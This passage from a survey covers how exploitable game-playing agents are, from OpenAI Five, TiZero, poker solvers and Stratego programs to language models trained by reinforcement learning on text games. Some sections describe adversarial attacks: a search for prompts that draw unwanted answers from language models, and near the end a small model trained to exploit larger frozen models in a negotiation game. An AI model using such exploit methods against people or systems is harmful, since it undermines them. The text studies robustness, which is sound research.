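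Berner and colleagues later trained an agent called Rerun from scratch, using the same method but the final version of the software from the start. With about 20% as much computation as OpenAI Five, Rerun won more than 98% of its games against it. If the two played each side equally often, a perfect player in OpenAI Five's place would have won at least half of those games, so OpenAI Five was highly exploitable in the technical sense. However, Rerun may just have been a better player. It had not trained specifically to beat OpenAI Five, and its wins do not reveal a blunder that weak players could use.

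### Variety in OpenAI Five's training

Unlike AlphaStar, OpenAI Five learned without human games. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions, to avoid forgetting how to beat older strategies. Each past version i has a score q_i, and the chance of choosing it is proportional to e^(q_i). If the current agent beats it, the score falls by

0.01/(N × p_i),

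where N is the number of past versions and p_i is the chance of choosing version i. If the current agent loses, the score stays the same. Dividing by p_i prevents a version from losing points faster just because it plays more often. Its expected drop per past-version game is 0.01/N times the current agent's chance of beating it, so opponents that still cause trouble remain in use longer.

The developers also varied the game by drawing heroes at random, changing the heroes' starting money, speed and other attributes, and altering the items the heroes bought. In matches with people, a script bought a fixed set of items for each hero, so without the item changes the agents would never have faced opponents using other items.

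In Dota 2, Roshan is a powerful creature that stays in one place and kills weak teams. Agents that met it early in training would learn to stay away and might never discover that they had become strong enough to fight it. The developers therefore gave Roshan a random amount of health in each game, so that even weak agents sometimes had a chance of killing it.

At one stage, all five heroes began to stay together, which won fights but gave up resources elsewhere on the map. The developers added variety by assigning heroes to random areas and penalising them for leaving, but a later experiment found little benefit. The paper does not compare how easily an adversary could beat agents trained with and without the other changes, so it cannot show which changes made OpenAI Five robust.

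### Searching for mistakes in football

Researchers can also look for weaknesses by changing where the game starts. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) did this in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* with TiZero, a program that plays Google Research Football. It controls ten of the eleven footballers on a team, and the game's own software controls the goalkeeper. TiZero had trained for 45 days through self-play and a hand-designed series of practice situations, and it outperformed earlier methods by a large margin.

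The search method, MADRID, does not train an adversary. It compares TiZero with 51 fixed reference policies, made up of 48 saved versions from TiZero's training and three bots that come with the game. For each position, it estimates TiZero's regret, or how much better another policy would have done there, as

V(R, T) − V(T, T),

where R is a reference policy, T is TiZero, and V is the first policy's result against the second. The result is 1 if the first policy scores the next goal, −1 if it concedes one, and 0 if neither side scores within 128 steps. A full match lasts 3,000 steps.

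MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball starts, and fills them with random positions for each reference policy. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a saved position and its reference policy.
2. Move the ball and players by small random amounts.
3. Estimate the regret from four repetitions.
4. Save the new position if its regret is higher than that of the position already in its cell.

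Keeping the best position in every cell produces a wide range of failures instead of many versions of the worst one. In random positions, TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies. In the positions MADRID found, the reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most other attempts ended without a goal. These figures may be somewhat high, because football is partly random and the search keeps the best results from only four repetitions.

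TiZero's mistakes were often basic. It passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal, and took shots from narrow angles where a reference policy first moved to a better position. The simple bots passed to better-placed teammates when TiZero did not. TiZero's players also sprinted all the time and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them. In one example, an opponent ran slowly past three defenders with the ball and scored.

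The objection to adding stones to a Go position also applies here. An opponent cannot place TiZero's players wherever it likes, so a mistake in a constructed position matters in a match only if play can reach a similar one. Some weaknesses are easier to exploit than others. An opponent can run slowly in almost any match, but an own goal that depends on the exact position of 20 players may never happen. MADRID shows that TiZero has weaknesses, but not how often an opponent could win by exploiting them.

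Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), presents MADRID after MAESTRO, the method that chose maps and opponents together in laser tag. MAESTRO uses difficult situations to train an agent, while MADRID searches for them after training. The thesis then uses a similar search to find prompts that lead language models to produce unwanted answers.

Samvelyan and colleagues suggest training TiZero further on the positions MADRID found, but they did not test this. A similar fix for KataGo did not stop new adversaries from beating it. A convincing test in football would therefore need to search for weaknesses again after the extra training, preferably with an adversary that has to reach its winning positions through play.

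## Poker and Stratego: training towards an equilibrium

AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and TiZero trained against a range of opponents, but nobody could calculate how much a best response would win from them. In small variants of poker, researchers can calculate this exactly, and in large ones they can put a lower bound on it. Much of the work on poker also uses algorithms designed to approximate an equilibrium directly, so it shows how robust the resulting agents can be.

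Hidden cards make the right policy partly random. If a player bets only with strong hands, the opponent knows to fold weaker ones, so a good policy sometimes bluffs. How often it should bluff depends on how often the opponent calls, and the opponent's best calling rate depends on how often the player bluffs.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced the method behind most strong poker programs of the following decade. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) keeps a table with a row for every situation a player can tell apart, meaning the player's own cards, the public cards and the betting so far. Each row holds a running total of regret for each action, which measures how much better that action would have done than the policies the player actually used. The algorithm repeats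 four steps:

1. Turn the totals into a policy. Each action gets a probability proportional to its total, or zero if the total is negative. If no total is positive, all actions are equally likely.
2. Calculate the expected payoff of every action in every situation, given both players' current policies.
3. Subtract the current policy's payoff in that situation from each action's payoff. Multiply the difference by the probability that chance and the opponent's choices lead there, and add the result to the action's total.
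4. Add the current policy to a running average.

For example, a player who has put 4 chips into the pot faces a bet, and starts by folding, calling and raising a third of the time each. Against the opponent's current policy, folding loses 4 chips, calling wins 3 on average and raising wins 1 on average. The player's policy averages 0, so the actions differ from that average by −4, +3 and +1. If chance and the opponent lead to this situation one time in ten, the totals become −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. In the next round of training, the player never folds, calls 75% of the time and raises 25% of the time.

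The opponent has changed too, so suppose calling now scores −2 and raising scores +2. The player's policy averages −1, the differences are −3, −1 and +3, and the totals become −0.7, +0.2 and +0.4. The player will now call a third of the time and raise two thirds of the time.

Step 3 leaves out the probability that the player's own choices lead to the situation. Policy-gradient methods include it, so they do little to correct mistakes in positions the agent avoids. The omission also helps when the opponent avoids a position. If the player would blunder there, the table still records what the opponent would gain by entering it. The opponent then starts to steer towards the position, and the player's regret for the blunder grows. CFR's drawback is that the table must cover the whole game.

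### Why the average policy approaches equilibrium

Suppose the algorithm runs for T rounds in a two-player zero-sum game. Let m be player 1's average payoff over those rounds, and let x and y be the two players' average policies. Player 1's average regret, R₁, is the gap between m and what the best single policy would have scored against the same opponents. Player 2's regret, R₂, has the opposite sign because player 2 wins whatever player 1 loses:

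R₁ = (max over x′ of u(x′, y)) − m

R₂ = m − (min over y′ of u(x, y′))

Adding the two equations cancels m and leaves the highest score anyone could get against y minus the lowest score anyone could hold x to. This difference equals the exploitability of x plus the exploitability of y, so if both regrets approach zero, both average policies approach equilibrium.

Zinkevich and colleagues showed that keeping regret low in each situation keeps it low over the whole game. Average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds played, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

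The argument does not limit the exploitability of the latest policies, which can keep cycling, as in rock-paper-scissors, while their averages converge. The average policy has to play as if the player picked one past round at random before the game and used that round's policy throughout. Step 4 therefore gives more weight to rounds in which the player's own choices were more likely to lead to the situation.

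### A nearly perfect policy for limit hold'em

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, all players share up to five public cards, and there are four rounds of betting. The limit version fixes the size of every bet, so a player never has more than three actions to choose from. With two players, it has about 10^14 decision points. In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that the two-player limit game was "essentially weakly solved". "Weakly" means that the solution covers play from the start of the game, and "essentially" means that it is still very slightly exploitable.

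Their program, Cepheus, used CFR+, a faster variant that resets negative regret totals to zero. The calculation ran on 4,800 processors for 68 days, and compression reduced the memory it needed from 262 to 10.9 tebibytes. The resulting policy has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game, which means a perfect opponent would win about one big blind per thousand games on average. The big blind is a compulsory bet at the start of each game.

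This result covers every legal way of playing, including strange ones that no strong player would try. The team could verify it because it is possible to compute a best response to a policy in limit hold'em. The conventional calculation has to go through the entire game tree, but Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) developed a faster one in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*.

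### Strong no-limit programs against a local best response

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips, and the version used in the Annual Computer Poker Competition has more than 10^160 decision points. Teams therefore solved a smaller, abstract version of the game. They grouped similar hands, allowed only a few bet sizes, and ran a variant of CFR on what was left. During a real game, the program treated each bet as the most similar one in the abstract game.

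Programs built this way were closely matched. In 2016 no match between two of the top three had an average margin above 0.024 big blinds a hand. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) then tested the second- and third-placed programs, Slumbot and Act1, against an opponent built to exploit them. They also tested two earlier University of Alberta programs, both called Hyperborean.

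Their opponent, local best response, does no learning. It can ask the program how likely it would be to take each action with any hand, and uses the answers as follows:

1. Start by assuming that the program is equally likely to hold any pair of cards not already in view.
2. After each of the program's actions, multiply the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would have taken that action with it, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
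3. Estimate the value of each available action. Assume that the program may fold in reply, but that otherwise both players just check or call until the end.
4. Take the action with the highest value, or fold if none is above zero.

Suppose a program is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, and bets 80% of the time with the strong one and 20% with the weak one. After a bet, it has the strong hand with probability 0.8. If local best response can beat only the weak hand and must add 5 chips to a pot of 15 to call, calling is worth 0.2 × 15 − 0.8 × 5 = −1 chips on average, so local best response folds unless a raise looks better.

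Local best response plays legal poker, so it cannot win more on average than a true best response. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, as are the winnings of the adversaries that Timbers and colleagues trained against AlphaZero. The table gives local best response's winnings in big blinds per hand for different sets of available actions. When it was allowed to bet, it did so only in the last two betting rounds.

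| Program | Fold or call | Fold, call, bet the pot, all in | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1.05 | 4.04 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 0.72 | 3.85 | 4.68 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 0.52 | 4.02 | 3.76 |
| Act1 2016 | 0.41 | 2.60 | 3.30 |
| Program that groups no cards | −0.42 | −0.54 | 2.40 |

A player who folds every hand loses 0.75 big blinds per hand. Each of the four competition programs would lose at least four times that against the opponent that best exploits it. These losses are more than a hundred times the margins that separated the top programs in the competition. Slumbot beat Act1 head to head, but Act1 lost less to local best response.

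These figures show that the tournament revealed almost nothing about how much the programs could lose. A person might not have been able to win three big blinds a hand, however, because local best response was given each program's exact probabilities for every hand, and a human opponent would have to work them out from play.

### Why abstraction leaves gaps

Most of the losses came from grouping cards. The programs almost certainly included pot-sized and all-in bets in their abstract games, so they did not need to translate these bets into other ones. They still lost between 2.6 and 4 big blinds a hand when local best response used only these bets. A program that groups two hands together has to play them identically, even when the difference between them decides who should win, and an opponent who distinguishes them can profit from this.

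Restricting the bet sizes a program considers also makes it exploitable. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips on the last round, and a program has learned to fold half its hands against a pot-sized bet. A bluff of 100 then breaks even, because it wins the pot half the time and loses 100 chips the other half. If the opponent bets only 40 and the program treats the bet as 100, the bluff still wins the pot half the time but loses only 40 chips otherwise, for an average profit of 30 chips.

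The program in the last row of the table has this weakness. It groups no cards, but its abstract game allows only folding, calling, betting the pot and going all in. An exact best response limited to these actions would win 0.09 big blinds a hand. Local best response won 2.40 when it could use 56 bet sizes. The solver was close to an equilibrium of the abstract game, but the guarantee did not extend to bets outside it.

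The same row shows how loose the lower bound can be. With only the four familiar actions, local best response lost 0.54 big blinds a hand to a program that an exact best response would have beaten. Local best response can also bet too early. Against a program that always calls, a best response would win about 50 big blinds a hand by waiting for all the cards before going all in. Local best response won 34 when it could bet from the start, because it went all in as soon as it was ahead. It won 49 when it had to wait until the last two rounds to bet.

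Lisý and Bowling expected that closely approximating an equilibrium in no-limit hold'em would need a substantially different approach. Later programs, including the one Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues describe in *DeepStack*, work out their play for the current situation during the hand, and the 2016 figures do not apply to them. Their methods must track every hand a player might hold, which is manageable with the 1,326 possible hands in hold'em but not in a game with far more hidden information.

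### How DeepNash stops learning from cycling

Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each of the two players secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10 × 10 board, with more than 10^33 possible arrangements to choose from. Players take turns moving a piece. When two pieces meet, both players see what they are, and the higher-ranking one usually captures the other. A player wins by capturing the opponent's flag.

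Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained DeepNash entirely by self-play, without human games or search. Its learning algorithm, Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), changes the rewards so that learning settles instead of circling around the equilibrium:

1. Choose a reference policy for each player. Whenever a player takes an action with probability p, and the reference policy gives that action probability q, subtract η × log(p/q) from the player's reward and add it to the opponent's. The constant η sets the strength of the penalty.
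2. Train both players on these rewards until their policies stop changing.
3. Use the resulting policies as the new references, and go back to step 1.

The penalty reduces a player's reward for moving far from the reference, which damps the cycle. The amount one player loses is added to the other's reward, so the game remains zero-sum. In the idealised version, step 2 always leads to a single resting point. That point is not yet an equilibrium of the original game, but repeating the process produces a sequence of resting points that converges to one.

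Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. With η = 0.2 and reference policies that choose heads 99.9% of the time, learning settles at 89.6% heads for the player who wins by matching and 26.3% for the other. Solving the same equations again gives about 47% and 39% in the next round, then about 48% and 50% in the round after that.

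Unlike CFR, R-NaD does not need an average over past policies, which is hard to store when each policy is a large neural network. But the proof applies to exact policies, and DeepNash's network only approximates them.

### What DeepNash's results measured

In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, a website for Stratego players. This put it third on both the 2022 and all-time leaderboards. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing programs, none of which it had played against in training.

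Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, question how much the Gravon games show. By 2022 most strong players had left the site, and its final ranking for the year lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed policy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. Sokota and colleagues built a competing program, but results from the 2023 world championship support their criticism. DeepNash won 19 demonstration games there and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players it faced beat it.

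Perolat and colleagues describe DeepNash as converging to an approximate equilibrium, but they did not measure its exploitability. They say estimating a best response during training is computationally intractable in Stratego. Training one adversary against the finished program would have taken less computation and given a lower bound on its exploitability.

The team learned about weaknesses from Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who played against successive versions. The network gave small probabilities to obvious blunders, so an opponent could exploit it by making harmless moves until it blundered. A program with a one-in-a-thousand chance of blundering on each move, for example, has a 63% chance of blundering at least once in a thousand moves. The team therefore removed actions with a probability below 3% and added checks for remaining mistakes.

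Two of these checks seemed to prevent mistakes against people, but they made no significant difference when DeepNash played a version of itself without them. A developer who tested only against copies of the program would have had little reason to add them.

The gap is now hard to fill. When Sokota and colleagues asked for a match between DeepNash and their own program, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

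### Exploitability across training methods

Rudolph and colleagues compared R-NaD with other training methods on five games small enough for exact measurement, including phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players cannot see each other's marks. For each of seven methods in each game, they tried 50 combinations of settings, then retrained the five best with ten new random seeds. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

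The three ordinary policy-gradient methods performed roughly equally. R-NaD and neural fictitious play sometimes matched them but usually did worse. Policy-space response oracles did poorly in most of the games, and ESCHER, a neural-network method based on CFR, was uncompetitive in all five. These results are weak evidence of how R-NaD would compare in a run as large as DeepNash's, because all the methods still seemed to be improving after 10 million steps.

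Rudolph and colleagues found that the performance of the policy-gradient methods depended heavily on the entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly training rewards randomness. The best average results came from values between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Earlier studies may therefore have rejected these methods after testing them with unsuitable settings.

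Even the good methods remained noticeably exploitable. In a variant of the board game Hex with hidden moves, one of the three reached an exploitability of about 0.20, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1. An opponent playing the best response to it would average the same score as a player who wins 60% of games and loses the rest. A version of CFR that stores the whole game in a table reached about 0.001 after 512 rounds, so it is possible to compute a nearly unexploitable policy for this game, but the network did not learn one.

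### Newer Stratego agents

Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, also learns by regularised self-play. Training starts with strong regularisation and large updates, then reduces both together. When the team weakened the regularisation too quickly, the program improved fast at first but lost most of its randomness, which often made it easy to exploit. Training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

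In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won more Stratego titles than anyone else. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, and he earned extra money for every win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. It then won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the world championship.

The team also built a version for Barrage, a variant with eight pieces a side. Its network, playing without search, beat three of the world's top four players over 50 games each, though its win over Niemeijer was narrow, at 26–21 with 3 draws. In a second series, Ataraxos used search and beat him 31–14 with 5 draws, even though he'd had 50 games to study its style.

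This is a better test than DeepNash's, because a leading player had the time, the information and a reason to look for weaknesses. But years of public play had not revealed the cyclic attack on KataGo, so a hundred games cannot rule out a similar weakness in Ataraxos. Its code is public and it costs little to train, so other researchers could train an adversary against it.

An experiment with Ataraxos's search shows how a program can adapt too closely to itself. Before each move, Ataraxos guesses the opponent's hidden pieces and plays out possible continuations, using its own network to choose moves for both sides. A penalty keeps its final choice close to what the network would have played without search. Search raised the program's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218, but search without the penalty lowered it to 1,733. Sokota and colleagues explain that this unrestricted search exploited peculiarities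 of the program's own network that other opponents did not share.

Regularised self-play has also worked in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which players cannot see the whole map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with an ordinary policy-gradient method for seven days on four GPUs. The agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month trial on the public ladder, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A person has a real chance of finding a repeatable weakness over 256 games, but adversarial policies usually get far more practice.

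### Where the guarantees stop

The proof for CFR requires two players with opposite payoffs. In a general-sum game, one player's average payoff does not cancel the other's, so low regret for both players no longer implies an equilibrium. Even an exact equilibrium would not guarantee a good result with a partner who follows a different one. Sokota and colleagues applied their methods to Hanabi and averaged 24.65 points out of 25 in the two-player game, but both players were copies of Ataraxos, so the score does not show how well it would play with unfamiliar partners.

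An equilibrium player also gives up gains against weak opponents. A player should never bluff against someone who always calls, but an equilibrium policy in poker keeps bluffing. Lanctot and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Leduc poker.

In large games, covering every situation is the harder problem. CFR can do this when it can store the whole game in a table, which took about 11 tebibytes for the 10^14 decision points in Cepheus. Go has far too many states for that, so a program has to use a neural network and learn from a tiny sample of them. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* that a policy-gradient method can approach a regularised equilibrium in self-play without averaging, but such a proof does not remove the need to learn from a small sample of states in large games.

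Nobody appears to have shown that training towards an equilibrium removes weaknesses in a game as large as Go. Stratego has a larger game tree than Go, but DeepNash's results do not include a measurement of exploitability. Tseng and colleagues suggested DeepNash's method for Go but did not try it. It might not solve KataGo's problem with rings, because it mainly prevents cycling between strategies rather than errors in rare positions.

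## Language models trained by reinforcement learning on games

KataGo and DeepNash started as random networks and learned only from their own games. A language model is first trained on a huge body of text, which probably includes rules and advice for most of the games people play. If reinforcement learning then rewards the model for winning, the model might combine this knowledge into strategies that work in many games. It might also pick up a few habits that win the training games but fail elsewhere.

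Researchers have tested this mainly on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are small by current standards, and on games far simpler than Go.

### Learning from the result of a text game

In a text game, a program called the environment applies the rules and describes the current position in a prompt. The model replies with some reasoning and a move. The environment extracts the move, updates the position and prompts the other player. When the game ends, the winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser receives −1. Both receive 0 for a draw.

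A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the learning algorithm treats the whole reply as a single action. It makes every token the winner wrote more likely, including the reasoning, and the loser's tokens less likely. The algorithm does not identify which move decided the game, so the winner's blunders also become more likely. Such errors tend to average out over many games.

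Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models this way by self-play, with one network playing both sides. One side may have an advantage, as the first player does in tic-tac-toe, so the method keeps a running average b of the results for each side in each game. It then multiplies each update by

A = R − b,

where R is the reward. If the first player averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. For the second player, who averages −0.4, a win counts as 1.4 and a loss as −0.6. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped reasoning. Their reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and their accuracy on maths tests fell from 35% to 12%.

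### SPIRAL on unseen games

The training games were tic-tac-toe, a three-card game called Kuhn poker, and a bargaining game called Simple Negotiation. Some models trained on one game and others on all three. The paper mentions seven games not used in training and gives separate results for three of them: Snake, Pig Dice, and Truth and Deception. The table shows win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that was not used in this training.

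| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Negotiation | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 24.5% | 31.3% | 8.2% | – | – | – |
| Base model | 17.5% | 21.5% | 15.6% | 7.8% | 0.2% | 49.6% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 52.7% | 48.5% | 46.2% | 25.2% | 97.6% | 75.5% |
| Trained on tic-tac-toe | 56.6% | 24.4% | 30.5% | 28.1% | 97.6% | 79.9% |
| Trained on Kuhn poker | 31.0% | 48.5% | 28.7% | 27.7% | 98.8% | 81.6% |
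| Trained on negotiation | 27.7% | 16.8% | 39.1% | 26.4% | 98.6% | 82.8% |
| Trained on all three | 54.3% | 53.9% | 33.2% | 31.6% | 99.8% | 84.0% |

The base model, which has learned only to continue text, had an average win rate of 19% on the unseen games. Training on all three games raised this to 72%. But the base model did worse than a random player at tic-tac-toe and poker, probably because it often failed to give a valid move. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning how to take part in a game at all.

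The instruction-tuned model is a better control, because it was trained to follow instructions but not to play the games. It averaged 66% on the unseen games, about six percentage points below the model trained on all three training games. On those training games it was two points ahead, because it was much better at negotiation. Game training seems to have improved play on new games, but much less than the comparison with the base model suggests.

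Liu and colleagues also argue that each game teaches a particular skill. When the three single-game models played each other, the tic-tac-toe model did best at Snake, which they class as a spatial game. The poker model did best at Pig Dice, which depends on probability, and the negotiation model did best at Truth and Deception. Against Gemini, the same model did best of the three in each game, but by only 0.2 to 1.2 points.

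### New opponents

In Pig Dice, players roll a die to build up points and must stop before a bad roll wipes out the turn's total. The negotiation model won 98.6% of its games against Gemini and 1.1% against the other two single-game models. Any sensible player should win more than 1% of games by luck, so the negotiation model was probably making a gross mistake, and Gemini was failing even more often. Tested only against Gemini, the model would have seemed nearly perfect.

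Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training against fixed opponents. Models trained against a random player collapsed. Training against Mistral Small 3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. Self-play produced better average results on games and reasoning tests.

The paper also reports win rates during training. The model trained against Flash-Lite won 0% of its games against it after 16 updates, 37.5% after 128 and 62.5% after 384. The self-play model consistently won between 50% and 53% of games against its version from 16 updates earlier. The paper interprets the rising rate as exploitation of a fixed opponent and the steady rate as continued learning. Neither conclusion follows from these figures, because any improving player wins more often against a fixed opponent, and a player that had stopped improving would also win about half its games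 against a recent copy of itself.

The paper reports win rates instead of exploitability, a much stricter test that Kuhn poker would have allowed. A single round has only 12 situations in which a player must decide, so researchers could estimate how often the model bets in each and calculate a best response. The model also sees earlier rounds, so they would have to repeat this for different histories.

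The choice of training opponent can matter even in very simple games. In *GIFT* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a 46% success rate at tic-tac-toe after training against Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 75% after training against Qwen3-14B. The paper suggests that training against Qwen3-14B, which it calls the stronger opponent, produced more robust strategies. This is possible, but a higher success rate alone is not evidence of robustness against other opponents.

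### Transfer to reasoning tests

*SPIRAL* mainly claims that playing games improves reasoning in general. The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The imitation models learned from 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, played against itself.

| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
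| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play did better than imitation for every starting model, so the gain does not come only from seeing games. The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, but the two models that had already received further training gained 2 points or less, so game training may mostly help base models use abilities they already have.

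Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest Qwen model's score to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games together. Kuhn poker uses only three cards and is unlikely to teach much mathematics. Liu and colleagues think it teaches habits of reasoning, such as working through cases one by one. They used GPT-4.1 to classify the transcripts, and it found this habit in 72% of games late in training and 71% of maths solutions. The similar percentages fit their explanation but do not show that the models carried the habit over from the games.

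*MARSHAL* (2025) similarly reports that self-play in cooperative and competitive two-player games improves performance when models work together in general multi-agent systems. These results provide little evidence about robustness, because a maths problem does not adapt to the model's weaknesses as an opponent can.

### Changing the payoffs

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b-it, an instruction-tuned model with about 2 billion parameters, on the iterated prisoner's dilemma and then changed the payoffs. In each round of the training game, two players choose to cooperate or defect. They score 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 4 and the other player scores 0.

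The prompt showed these payoffs in a table and gave both players' previous moves. It called the actions "action1" and "action2" and never named the game, so that the model could not simply recall a textbook answer. The researchers tried several rewards:

- The selfish reward was the model's own payoff.
- The deontological reward took away 3 points when the model defected against a player who had just cooperated.
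- The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs.

In the main experiments, the model trained for 1,000 episodes against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. With the selfish reward, it learned to defect nearly all the time. This is a poor long-term policy against tit-for-tat, since steady defection earns 1 point a round and steady cooperation earns 3. The reward for each move was that round's payoff, which probably explains why the model did not learn to account for later rounds.

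The researchers then tested the models on four other games with the same prompt format, against an opponent that moved at random. They averaged the results over five training runs. The models made much the same choices in every game. The deontological model still almost never defected against a cooperator, and the utilitarian model almost always cooperated.

The utilitarian model wrongly cooperated in a game called Defective Coordination, where two defectors score 4 each, two cooperators score 1 each, and players who choose differently score nothing. Against a random opponent, defecting gives an average combined score of 4 and cooperating gives 1. The model had apparently learned to cooperate, which produced the highest combined score in training, without learning to choose whichever action gives the highest combined score.

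The deontological result is also weak evidence that the model used the payoffs, because the norm depends only on the players' moves. A model that ignored the payoff table could follow the norm equally well in all five games.

Another problem is that the paper's sample prompts for all five games give the previous round's score as 4 points for the model and 0 for its opponent, which contradicts the payoffs in the four new games. If the actual tests used the same sentence, the models received conflicting information.

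### Payoffs or action labels

Tennant and colleagues checked whether their models had learned about the payoffs or about the names of the actions. They changed the prompt in several ways:

- **New names:** They called the actions "action3" and "action4". The models made similar choices to those they made with the original names.
- **Exchanged names:** They kept the original names but swapped their meanings. The selfish model continued to choose "action2", which had meant defect in training and now meant cooperate.
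- **Rearranged table:** They changed the order of the rows, the columns or both. Only changing both made a significant difference. The selfish model then cooperated about as often as it had previously defected, apparently because cooperation now occupied defection's old place in the table.
- **Payoffs in sentences:** They replaced the table with four sentences. The models' choices were very similar.
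- **No payoffs:** They described two friends deciding whether to clean their flat, or named the prisoner's dilemma without giving its payoffs. The models' choices moved closer to random but still leaned towards what training had rewarded.

A context-invariant policy would have chosen the same outcome whatever the actions were called, but these models had partly learned to choose a particular name or position. The test with new names could not rule this out because, as Tennant and colleagues acknowledge, a model might have matched the new names to the old ones by their order ("action3" comes before "action4", just as "action1" comes before "action2").

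The control, Gemma without fine-tuning, did little to separate the effects of pretraining from those of the game because it mostly failed to give a legal answer to the structured prompts. Instructing it to follow deontological or utilitarian values did not make legal answers more common.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to prove that the model had generalised. This is a fair criticism of the successful transfers, but the similarity makes the failures stronger evidence of brittleness, because swapping two labels in a familiar game is an even smaller change than moving to a new one.

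### The same board in a different format

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, tested how language models respond to changes in the way tic-tac-toe is presented. They trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, rewarding them for choosing a best move. An exhaustive search had already identified the best moves, so the models did not have to learn from wins and losses which moves were good. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a model handles a solved game than of what it would learn through self-play.

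When the prompt described the board in words, the strongest model chose a best move 73% of the time. Replacing X and O with random symbols lowered its score slightly. Drawing the board with text characters lowered it to 44%, although the position and the payoffs were the same. Combining both changes often brought the models' scores close to what they were before training.

Rotating or reflecting a tic-tac-toe board also leaves the game unchanged. On boards related in this way, the models chose matching moves only about 57% of the time, whether or not they had trained on other versions of the same board. Some of the mismatches may not be mistakes, because a position can have several equally good moves. Averaging over the symmetries, as KataGo does, would be harder when the input is ordinary text.

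The team also tested the original models, without game training, while forcing them to use the required answer format. These models chose a best move between 0.4% and 8% of the time, compared with 27% to 76% for the trained models, so training did more than teach the format. A player that picks legal moves at random is a stronger baseline. In positions with at least five legal moves, it would choose a best move 39% of the time, compared with 64% for the strongest trained model. With one or two legal moves, those rates rise to 76% and 83%.

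Nagar and Tan then found that, even before training, simple classifiers could tell from the networks' activations whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. The classifiers could also partly identify the strategic situation, such as the need to block an opponent's winning move, but were no better at this after training. Training seems to have made information about the stage of the game more prominent without adding new strategic concepts. The researchers limit this conclusion to the seven properties they tested in small models.

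### Training an adversary against a frozen model

Unlike these tests of unseen games, payoffs and formats, *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) included an opponent trained against the finished model, which makes it closer to the attacks on Go programs. In one experiment, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct learned by reinforcement learning to play a general-sum game called Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that stayed fixed and used little reasoning. As the attacker learned, its reward rose and the victim's fell. A similar attack succeeded against GPT-5 nano.

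Neither victim had received the paper's game training, so these attacks show only that a small model can learn to exploit larger general-purpose ones. A new attacker then faced an agent trained on the game with a method called Advantage Alignment. This agent's policy resembled tit-for-tat, rewarding cooperation and punishing attempts to exploit it. The attacker could not exploit the agent and learned to cooperate instead.

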